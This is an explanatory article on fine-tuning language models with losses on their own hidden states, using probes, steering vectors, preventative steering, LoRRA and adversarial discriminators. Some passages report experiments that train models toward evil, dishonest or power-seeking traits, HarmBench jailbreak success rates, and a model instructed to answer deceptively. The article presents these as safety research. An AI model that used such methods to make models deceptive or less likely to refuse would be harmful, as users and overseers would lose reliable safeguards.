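# Training Neural Networks on Geometric Measurements of Their Own Hidden States

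## What does it mean to train a model on a measurement of its hidden states?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below. In a language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. Each list is called a hidden state, or activation. A hidden state is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, so hidden states have a geometry. We can measure how far a point lies along a direction, the distance between two points, or the shape of a group of points.

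Some of these measurements track properties people care about, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Researchers mostly use them to monitor a model, or to steer it by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. Researchers can also train on them, by fine-tuning the network's weights to change the measurement in the hope that the model's behaviour changes too.

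### Hidden states and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers have two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Both parts add a vector to the hidden state and leave what was already there in place. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write one layer as

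h′ = h + Attn(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running sum is called the residual stream. A vector that layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 30 unless something in between cancels it, so a measurement at one layer can be relevant to an output computed much later. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the sum has 12,288 entries per token. As Barez and colleagues point out, the residual stream's arithmetic doesn't favor any entry over another, so a single entry need not mean anything, and a property may lie along any direction in the space, spread over thousands of entries.

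### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a single number that falls as the network does better. Each training step computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is the same process starting from a trained model. Its loss is usually computed from the model's outputs, as the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

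Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. The common shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep the original weight matrix W₀ frozen and train a small addition to it, so that the output for an input x becomes

W₀x + BAx

B and A are thin matrices, and their product has a low rank r, so it can change the output in only r independent directions. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough, and the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Subtracting BA restores the original model, which is useful when an experiment needs a frozen reference model.

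This procedure also works with a loss computed from hidden states instead of outputs. A hidden state depends on the weights too, so any smooth function of it has a gradient with respect to them, and training can raise or lower that function's value. However, a loss computed at layer 18 has a gradient only for the weights that feed into layer 18, so the layers above keep their weights and only their inputs change.

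### Four things to measure

The simplest measurement is a projection. Take a direction u, scaled to length 1, and compute the dot product with the hidden state:

u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … 

If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the projection of h onto u is 3. When u is a direction along which a property such as honesty appears to vary, called a concept direction, the projection roughly measures how strongly that property is present.

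Cosine similarity divides out the lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. In the example it is 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling h to (6, 8) doubles the projection but leaves the cosine at 0.6. This difference hardly matters for monitoring, but it matters for training because a network can raise a projection just by making its hidden states longer, and a loss that rewards projection without a cap has no minimum. A cosine target removes that option, but it ignores length altogether. A loss can also apply the cosine to differences between hidden states. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes such a loss, which penalises difference vectors that should be parallel but are not.

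Squared distance compares two hidden states entry by entry:

‖a − b‖² = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …

Training a model to minimize the distance between two hidden states is far stricter than training it to reach a target value for a projection. The distance is zero only when the two states agree in every entry, whereas the projection target fixes one number out of thousands. The second state usually comes from another network, a frozen reference model, or the same model on a different prompt.

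The last measurement concerns groups. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" They first map each hidden state to a handful of coordinates, φ(h) = Ah + b, and then average over all prompts x that share a value v (all prompts that mention June, for instance):

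μ̂_v = average of φ(h_x) over the prompts with value v

Each value has a target position μ_v, and the measurement is the average of ‖μ̂_v − μ_v‖² over the values, where μ̂_v is the average position of the prompts with that value. In the months task the targets lie on circles. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a target. This loss does not constrain directions outside the chosen coordinates (14 for months and 3 for a second task). It also does not constrain individual prompts, which can move in opposite directions without changing their average, so Todd and colleagues add a term for the spread within each group.

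### Finding a concept direction

The direction for a projection has to come from data. Finding it starts with two sets of text that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple true and false statements that followed a fixed template, such as which country a city is in. For a refusal direction, the two sets are prompts that the model refuses and matched prompts that it answers.

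One must also choose which layer and token to measure. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt that ended in a true statement, copied its hidden states one at a time into a run on a nearly identical prompt that ended in a false one, and measured how much each copy changed the model's true-or-false output. The states that affected the output included a group over the statement's last word and the punctuation after it. For LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, they then recorded the hidden state at layer 15 on the closing punctuation mark.

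With the hidden states in hand, the quickest method is to subtract averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean hidden state over the true statements and μ⁻ the mean over the false ones. Dividing θ by its length gives u.

Logistic regression, a more involved method, fits a probe, which is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a statement is true from its hidden state h. The estimate is p = σ(θ·h), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the θ that minimises the average cross-entropy over the data, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The fitted θ is the concept direction. In a typical set-up, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the mean activation, leaves out the constant term so that the direction passes through the origin, trains for 1,000 steps on 70% of the statements and tests on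 the remaining 30%.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give quite different answers. Suppose the hidden states also carry a second feature, which varies independently of truth in the data but whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts θ to cancel the interference, which improves classification but makes θ a worse estimate of the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which matches the difference of means only in special cases.

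They also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They added each direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE", on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the model's confidence for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions fitted on city statements and their negations, the difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33. In the reverse test, from true to false, they scored 0.97 and 0.52. Yet the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, reports similar scores for the difference of means, 0.88 and 0.98. The gap between the two methods is smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression scored slightly higher in one of the two tests.

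This matters when choosing a training target, because the obvious way to choose a probe is by its accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe for truth and finds that logistic regression and another linear classifier were the most accurate, while the difference of means was somewhat less accurate. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore favour the direction that had less effect on the model's output, at least in the 13B model.

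Another problem is that a vector labeled a "truth direction" may track something else that correlated with truth in the examples. Marks and Tegmark fitted one direction on text unrelated to truth, using only whether the last word was likely or unlikely. Adding it to false statements still scored 0.70 in the 13B model, probably because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the test statements, which were about Spanish vocabulary. On other datasets, where likely text tends to be false, the same probe did worse than chance at identifying true statements.

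All of this assumes that the concept lies along a line. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that every concept does, and the weak version is that at least some do. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi et al., 2025) finds much better support for the weak version. Positions on a circle, as in the months task, need at least two dimensions, so no single projection can capture them.

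### The general objective

Most methods that train on a measurement fit one formula:

L = L_task + λ·m(h)

L_task is an ordinary loss on outputs. The term m(h) is a representation-level loss, one of the four measurements with its sign chosen so that lower is better. For example, m(h) is −u·h to raise a projection, u·h to lower it, and ‖a − b‖² to pull two states together. The weight λ sets how much L_task may rise for a given drop in m(h). Some methods drop L_task. Todd and colleagues trained on the positions of averages with no loss on answers, and *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* describes switching off the next-token loss and checking behaviour only afterwards.

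If the loss is u·h, the projection of the hidden state h onto the direction u, then its gradient is Jᵀu, where J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the weights. A gradient descent step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀu, which changes h by about −ηJJᵀu and the projection by about −η‖Jᵀu‖². This last quantity is never positive, so a small enough step cannot increase the projection. But JJᵀu does not generally point along u, so h also moves in other directions. Other hidden states change too, because all tokens and prompts share the same weights. Many methods therefore add a retain loss, which penalises changes on data that the training should not affect.

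### Where the idea came from

Hidden-layer targets are older than the transformer. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted to compress a large image classifier, the teacher, into a thinner and deeper student. They picked a middle layer in each and trained the lower part of the student to minimise

½‖t(x) − r(s(x))‖²

where t(x) and s(x) are the teacher's and student's hidden states for an image x, and r is a small trained map that makes up for their different widths. Only then did they train the whole student on outputs. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark a student with about 2.5 million weights reached 91.61% accuracy, against 90.18% for a teacher with 9 million. When they instead trained the student's lower half to predict the class labels, the second stage failed to learn, so the choice of hidden target made a real difference.

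Linear probes were meant to measure a network without changing it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to the hidden state h of each layer of an image network, and compared these probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Alain and Bengio blocked the gradient from probe to model so that the probes could never influence the network. Training a model on a probe's score requires removing that block so that the gradient can change the model's weights.

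In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) brought reading and controlling hidden states under one name. For reading, they ran a model on paired prompts (one asking for honesty, one for dishonesty), subtracted one prompt's hidden states from the other's, and took the main direction along which the differences varied. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough, and projecting onto the honesty direction told held-out cases apart more than 90% of the time. For control, they added the direction to hidden states or removed it, and they also fine-tuned LoRA adapters towards shifted hidden states. They warned that what works for reading may not work for control.

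That warning matters most for training. Researchers fit a concept direction to a model with particular weights, and its link with behaviour is established only for those weights. Fine-tuning then changes the weights, and tends to do so in whatever way most easily moves the measurement, which is a hazard of optimising any proxy. It remains to be tested whether a quantity that predicts behaviour still does so after training has moved it.

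## How does training on a measurement differ from reading it or steering with it?

Researchers can use a concept direction w to read, steer or train a network. Reading computes the projection w·h of the hidden state h and leaves the network unchanged. Steering replaces h with h + αw while the model runs, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. Training changes the weights along the gradient of w·h, so the effect persists in later runs and extends to inputs that were not in the training data.

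### A worked example

Let a one-layer network compute h = Wx, where W has the columns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let w = (1, 0, 0). The input x = (1, 0) picks out the first column of W, so the hidden state h is (2, 1, 0) and the reading w · h is 2.

Steering with α = −2 adds (−2, 0, 0), which gives (0, 1, 0) and a reading of 0. Steering does not change W, so the next run starts from a reading of 2 again.

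To train on the measurement, we can use w·h as the loss. Its gradient with respect to W is wxᵀ, a matrix with 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. A gradient step of size 2 subtracts 2 from the top left weight of W, so the first column becomes (0, 1, 0). The hidden state for x is then the same as it was with steering. But the step also changes the hidden state for x′ = (0.5, 1), an input that wasn't used to compute the gradient.

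| | Hidden state of x | Hidden state of x′ |
|---|---|---|
| After reading | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0.5, 1) |
| While steering the run on x | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0.5, 1) |
| After the training step on x | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) |

The step changes the hidden state of another input z by −2(x·z)w, so the size of the change depends on how much z overlaps with x. The overlap of x′ with x is 0.5, so its reading falls by 1. The input (0, 1) has no overlap with x, so its hidden state does not change. The effect of steering does not depend on overlap, so steering with α = −2 would lower the reading of x′ by the full 2, to −1.

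LoRA works the same way. As *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out, a rank-1 adapter baᵀ adds the fixed direction b, scaled by aᵀz, so it is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. (In the example, b = −2w and a = x.) Sometimes the strength hardly varies. *interim research report mechanisms of awareness* describes training a LoRA adapter on a single MLP of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make the model choose risky or safe options. The adapter learned one additive steering vector. Training a vector directly, without an adapter, also worked, but its cosine similarity with the adapter's vector was only about 0.5.

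The correspondence also holds for small changes in real MLPs, which are not linear. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares a small change to the hidden state entering an MLP with a small change to the MLP's weights. The effects on the output match term by term, except that changing the last weight matrix adds a term that steering before the MLP lacks. A vector added after the MLP can supply that term. In principle, steering could copy a fine-tuned model exactly by adding, for every input, the difference between its hidden states and the original model's.

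So training differs from steering in how it changes h, not in which hidden states it can reach. In ordinary steering, a researcher picks one vector and knows exactly what it adds to h. In training, the researcher specifies only that w·h should fall, and gradient descent determines the change to every trainable weight. In the one-layer example h happened to move straight along w, but it generally doesn't in a deep network.

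### What each operation assumes about the direction

Reading assumes that w is predictive, meaning that w·h goes up and down with the property on the inputs of interest, whatever the reason.

Steering assumes that w is causal, meaning that moving h along w makes the later layers change the output in the intended way. This assumption is easy to test, and it often fails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors built from 36 datasets. Each vector is the average of the differences between paired hidden states. Steering worked best where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and poorly where they were scattered or even at right angles to their average.

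Training requires a stronger assumption than reading or steering does. The link between w·h and the behaviour must still hold after the weights change, even though training can lower w·h by encoding the behaviour in directions other than w.

### Undoing the change, and paying for it

Leaving out the vector undoes steering, but undoing training requires subtracting the LoRA adapter, or restoring a saved copy of the weights if the training changed all of them. Either step also removes anything useful the model learned from the same training.

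At run time, reading takes one dot product per token and steering takes one vector addition, which is very little computation for a large model. But both need extra code to read or modify the hidden states on every run. Training stores the change in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the changed model without that code.

Some kinds of steering can have this advantage without training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) set out which edits fit into the weights. Removing the component of a layer's output along a unit vector w is a linear operation, so it is equivalent to replacing W by

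W′ = W − wwᵀW

Adding a constant vector is not, because the addition doesn't depend on the layer's input. In the worked example, W′ equals the matrix that the gradient step produced only because of the numbers chosen. If the second column of W had been (3, 0, 1), the projection would have removed the 3, but a gradient step on x would have left it in place.

Glass and colleagues then checked whether such edits last. They amplified a direction for brevity in the weights of five models, which cut the average reply from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens, and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. The three Llama models kept giving short replies, but SOLAR-10.7B went back to 128.2 tokens, slightly more than its original 126.5. Across all the experiments, which also covered a second behaviour, fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of the edits' change to the weights. The original behaviour can therefore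 return while the edit stays in place, and checking the weights along w would not reveal this.

Only a few experiments have used the same vector for both steering and training. *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) extracted an honesty vector from Llama-2-13b-chat, then compared adding it at run time with fine-tuning the model so that its hidden states pointed along it. On 41 open-ended prompts, a judge model rated the fine-tuned model more honest in 51% of comparisons and the steered one in 27%, with the rest tied. This result is suggestive, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few prompts (p = 0.13), and the fine-tuning also included an ordinary loss on answers.

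### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from hidden states, but the model may not use that property or the part of the hidden state that the probe relies on.

To see how the two can differ, suppose a hidden state has two entries, (t + n, n), where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and n is unrelated noise. The probe w = (1, −1) reads t perfectly because the noise cancels, even though the second entry alone carries no information about truth.

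Now suppose we train the model to lower this reading. A true statement with n = 0.5 gives h = (1.5, 0.5) and a reading of 1. The gradient of w·h with respect to h is w, so the loss pushes h along −w, for instance to (1, 1), where the reading is 0. Half of the drop came from raising the noise entry, and if the later layers use only the first entry, that half doesn't affect the model's answer.

Fitted probes tilt in this way, as Marks and Tegmark showed for logistic regression, and the tilt can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 linear probes in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the direction along which the two classes differ was 0.30 in one model, an angle of about 73 degrees, and 0.23 in the other. The probe weights also varied more with the questions used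 for fitting. A standard correction, described in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), is to multiply w by the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In the two-entry example, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0), the direction that carries truth. Training directly on a probe's score skips this correction because the gradient uses the raw weights.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. The probe had an AUC of 0.98, meaning it had a 98% chance of scoring a random true statement above a random false one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of 16,384. Then they removed 16 features at a time and counted how many True/False answers flipped.

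In a test of one probe at one layer of one model, removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6.1% of answers. Removing 16 that were both aligned with the probe and important to the output, as judged by gradients, flipped 12.1%, and removing 16 random features flipped 0.8%. But removing the best-aligned features shifted the probe's reading by 16%, while removing the features that met both criteria shifted it by only 5%. So some changes to the hidden state shift the probe's reading a lot but have little effect on the answers, and a loss on the probe's score would reward them. The probe's direction still affects the answers, since removing all of it flipped 18.1% of them.

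Other models show similar gaps:

- *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 when used for steering, and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four separate probes reached 0.530.
- In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth perfectly from hidden states, yet small doses of steering along the same direction had no consistent effect on how often the model told the truth. The model never told the truth in that setting to begin with, so the test could only have caught an increase.
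- *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) covers Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A full probe did as well as it could at every layer, but intervening had by far the most effect around layer 5, so the probe's accuracy was no help in choosing a layer.

It seems sensible to test a direction by steering with it before training on it, but a target that fails this test may still work in training. In the months task, writing the corrected positions into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, whereas Todd and colleagues reached 73.3% by training the model towards those positions.

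### Adding a vector while the model learns

Researchers can also steer a model during training by adding a vector to its hidden states. The vector changes what the weights learn, even though the loss contains no measurement of those states.

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant for data that would teach a model an unwanted trait. During fine-tuning it adds the vector v for that trait to the hidden state,

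h̃ = h + εv

and after training it takes the vector away. Adding an "evil" vector to keep a model from becoming evil sounds backwards. The idea is that if the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to.

In the one-layer example, suppose a reading of 3 fits the data best, so the loss is ½(w·h − 3)², and the model's own reading is 2. Ordinary training raises that reading to 3. Adding w with ε = 1 already brings the total to 3, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. With ε = 2 the total is 4, so training lowers the model's own reading to 1, and once the vector is removed, the model has less of the trait than it started with.

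In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on "evil" answers. They measured the cosine between the trait vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the hidden states. It was 0.0122 without the added vector and −0.0214 with it, so adding the vector reversed the push towards the trait. After training with preventative steering, and with the vector removed, the model's projection onto the trait vector was 7.0 lower than the original model's. After training without preventative steering, it was 5.7 higher. Preventative steering therefore changes the projection even though the projection is not part of the loss.

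Preventative steering also changed the model's behaviour. On a judge model's scale for evil from 0 to 100, answers averaged 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 with preventative steering at ε = 2. A random vector of the same length barely lowered the score. Preventative steering at ε = 9 brought the average down to 2.8. Training loss was lowest at ε = 0.75 and rose after that, as in the example, where the loss is zero at ε = 1 and positive on either side.

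The reversed gradient explains only part of this protection. When Grant and colleagues forced the gradient to point away from the trait at every layer, with no steering vector, one epoch of training on evil data gave a trait score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. But when they deleted the gradient's component along the trait vector during preventative steering, the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2. Much of the protection therefore remained. They found the same reversal across six traits and four models, but its size did not predict how well preventative steering worked. For hallucination in the same Qwen model, the gradient shifted strongly, but the trait score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

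Preventative steering can also keep the model from learning harmless habits. Grant and colleagues made a version of the evil data written entirely in capital letters, a habit that a selective method would still let the model learn. The model wrote 99.4% in capitals after ordinary fine-tuning but only 50.8% with preventative steering at ε = 2.

Steering at run time can reduce a model's accuracy more than preventative steering does. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%, but also made the model hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% with run-time steering and to 79% with preventative steering. Preventative steering also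 left scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, intact.

### An audit of the side effects

MMLU tests knowledge, so a stable score doesn't show that a model still refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues checked this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination, and added the matching vector at one layer. They varied the coefficient c, which plays the role of ε, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At each value they measured the trait, coherence, MMLU and three safety benchmarks: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

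MMLU moved by at most 2.1 percentage points within any sweep, and coherence held steady or rose slightly. The share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded was another matter:

| Model | Hallucination, c = 0 | Hallucination, c = 3 | Sycophancy, c = 0 | Sycophancy, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

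The hallucination vector made the models much safer on this benchmark but did little to reduce hallucination, its target, which stayed at 70% or above in every model. Most of the safety change came at c ≤ 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had made the models less likely to refuse, and that the vector largely counteracted this. The high attack rates at c = 0 are consistent with this explanation.

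With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and their direction varied by benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench score ended where it began, the StrongREJECT score improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts worsened from 42% to 59%. Any one of these results alone would have been misleading.

Each point in the audit comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, so the small sycophancy shifts may be partly noise. The drops for hallucination are too large and consistent to be noise. The weak effect on hallucination itself may not carry over to other set-ups, since Chen and Arditi did return the trait to its original level when they steered at every layer rather than one and used different data.

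### Steering the samples in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each response with others to the same prompt. If a behaviour almost never appears in the sampled responses, training rarely has an example of it to reinforce.

Vector-steered policy optimisation, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *VSPO*, uses steering to produce the missing samples. It has two stages. The first builds a steering vector v from 200 pairs of responses that a stronger model has rewritten in opposite styles. In the second, the model answers each prompt several times with βv added to its hidden states, for example with β = −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each response earns

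r = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ is the reward for the task, such as a correct answer, and α sets how much the behaviour counts. With α = 1 and r₀ = 1 for a correct answer, a correct response earns 1.3 at β = 0.3 and 0.7 at β = −0.3, and a wrong one at β = 0.3 earns 0.3. The update then computes the probabilities of these responses without the vector, so the model learns to produce unsteered what it produced while steered.

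VSPO strengthens a trait that preventative steering would weaken, because it removes the vector before computing the gradient. The weights therefore learn to produce the vector's effect themselves. In preventative steering, the vector stays in place while the gradient is computed, so the weights learn to offset it.

Zhang and colleagues used VSPO to train Qwen3-4B to give expert-level explanations on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A judge model's score for expertise rose from 26.3 to 64.3, and accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%. GRPO with the judge's score added to the reward reached an expertise score of only 30.6 and an accuracy of 63.5%. Training towards simple explanations instead lowered the expertise score to 12.4. On questions with misleading hints, VSPO raised accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2%.

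The behavioural part of the reward depends only on β, the dose of steering, and not on whether the response shows the behaviour. If the vector is poor, or stops working as the weights change, the model earns the reward without showing the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues name the quality of the vector as the method's main limitation, but they did test whether a vector keeps working during training by applying the same one to checkpoints from different stages of a run. It kept pushing explanations towards the expert style, more strongly in later checkpoints than in early ones. Their reinforcement learning runs lasted 100 steps, so it is less clear what would happen over much longer training.

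## How do losses move hidden states toward or away from a chosen direction?

Unlike preventative steering and VSPO, the five methods below measure the model's hidden states in the loss. Three of them train hidden states toward a representation of a concept, such as honesty. Representation misdirection for unlearning trains them toward a random vector, and circuit breakers train them away from their original states. All five methods date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested on open models of that time, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Researchers still use one of the losses as a standard baseline in 2026.

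The earlier example, with hidden state (3, 4), concept direction u = (1, 0), and a cosine of 0.6, makes the losses easier to compare. From here on, for a given token, h₀ is the hidden state in the frozen reference model and h is the hidden state in the model being trained.

### Low-rank representation adaptation

In their work on representation engineering, Zou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to reproduce the effect of steering. They named the method low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA. For honesty, one training step goes like this:

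1. Take an instruction and its answer from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Run the frozen model on the pair three times: unchanged (x), with the request "Give a truthful answer" (x⁺), and with "Give an untruthful answer" (x⁻).
2. At each target layer, subtract to get a contrast vector, v = h₀(x⁺) − h₀(x⁻).
3. Set the target to h₀(x) + αv, where α is the strength. The target can also include a multiple of a fixed concept direction.
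4. Run the model with its adapters on x, and adjust the adapters to reduce the distance to the target.

The loss is therefore

L = ‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + αv)‖

summed over the target layers, and it counts only the tokens of the answer. The adapters sit on the attention weights. There is no loss for predicting the Alpaca answer, which only supplies tokens to measure.

With v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the target for (3, 4) is (5, 4). The target keeps the second entry at 4, so the loss penalises any change to it. LoRRA can therefore omit a separate retain loss, at least for the tokens and layers that its loss covers.

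Zou and colleagues tested LoRRA on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. LoRRA raised LLaMA-2-Chat's accuracy from 31.0% to 42.3% in the 7B model and from 35.9% to 47.5% in the 13B model. Steering with contrast vectors reached 47.9% and 54.0%, so LoRRA achieved about two thirds of the gain from steering. But steering with contrast vectors runs the model on extra prompts for every input, which took over three times the compute, while LoRRA added almost none. Steering with one fixed honesty vector reached only 34.1% and 42.4%. Computing a new vector for each input seems to have mattered more than whether the method changed the hidden states or the weights.

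They also trained adapters toward or away from immorality and power-seeking, and tested them on 30 text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which scores a player's harmful choices. Training away from these traits lowered the 7B model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and barely changed its game reward (19.5 to 19.4). Training toward them raised the immorality score to 110.0. In the 13B model, training toward the traits had little effect (immorality rose from 96.6 to 97.6 and power-seeking from 105.4 to 105.5), so a loss that works in one direction can fail in the other.

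### Representation tuning

Ackerman's representation tuning, which the previous section compared with steering, uses a fixed honesty direction and a cosine. The direction comes from true and false statements. Each statement appears once with an honest persona and a correct label, and once with a dishonest persona and an incorrect label. The difference of means between the two versions, scaled to length 1, gives u. The loss is

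L = 0.5 · (1 − cos(h, u)) / 2 + a token loss with a lower weight

where the token loss is the usual cross-entropy on the model's answer. Ackerman applied the cosine term at layers 11 to 17 of Llama-2-13b-chat, at a single token, the line break just before the answer. Only the value and output matrices of attention changed, because a search over the model's parts had found attention the most effective place to train. The training prompts left out the personas, so the model had to produce the honest direction without being told to be honest.

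For (3, 4), the cosine term starts at 0.5 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.1, and it reaches zero only when the second entry is zero. The slope of the cosine at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096), so a small training step raises the first entry and lowers the second. In a real model, the second entry stands for everything in the hidden state outside the chosen direction, including the topic of the question, and a cosine of exactly 1 would erase all of it. The method therefore relies on never reaching the cosine term's minimum. Ackerman stopped training when the validation loss levelled off, and added the token loss to keep the output from degenerating.

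Since representation tuning includes a token loss, the honest behaviour might have come from that loss alone. Ackerman checked this by training other models on the token loss only. Judge models then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. These are the verdicts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 morally ambiguous questions and on 21 prompts that give the model a reason to lie, such as a travel agent's commission on a dirty resort:

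| | Ambiguous: trained model more honest | Ambiguous: original more honest | Reason to lie: trained model more honest | Reason to lie: original more honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token loss only | 30% | 30% | 33% | 24% |
| Cosine and token loss | 65% | 15% | 71% | 19% |

GPT-4, the other judge, gave similar verdicts. The token loss alone never produced a significant change on these open-ended questions, though it worked well on simple true-or-false questions like those in training. So the cosine term contributed, and it helped most on questions that differed from the training data. The comparison is imperfect because training updated all the matrices in layers 11 to 17 of the token-only models, instead of two per layer.

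Ackerman also trained models toward dishonesty, and the tuned and steered models were about equally dishonest, with no significant difference. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed about the same on Wikipedia articles after tuning, but Ackerman noticed that the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

### A discriminator in place of a direction

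If training lowers the loss by exploiting a quirk of a fixed direction, nothing in the loss corrects this. *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaces the direction with a small classifier, the discriminator, and keeps retraining it as the model changes. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator and a detector of generated images train against each other.

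The discriminator D reads the last token's hidden states from the last five layers and outputs the probability that they show the target concept. It has one hidden layer of 512 units. To make a model more truthful, Zhang and colleagues took 500 Alpaca instructions and added "Please give a truthful answer" to half of them. Training then alternates between two losses:

L_D = average of −log D(h) over prompts with the request and −log(1 − D(h)) over prompts without it

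L_model = average of −log D(h) over all prompts

Minimising L_D trains the discriminator to tell the two groups apart while the model stays fixed. Minimising L_model then trains LoRA adapters, with the discriminator frozen, until the discriminator places every prompt in the truthful group. The discriminator trains again on the new hidden states, and the two steps alternate until it can no longer separate the groups. If one version of the discriminator classifies hidden states as truthful because of a quirk, the next version can learn to ignore that quirk.

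There is no retain loss, and L_D and L_model don't rule out both groups of prompts moving together to a new place, since the discriminator couldn't tell them apart there either. Zhang and colleagues plotted the hidden states during one run and found that the group already at the target stayed there while the other merged into it. But this is weak evidence because they used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions without preserving positions or distances.

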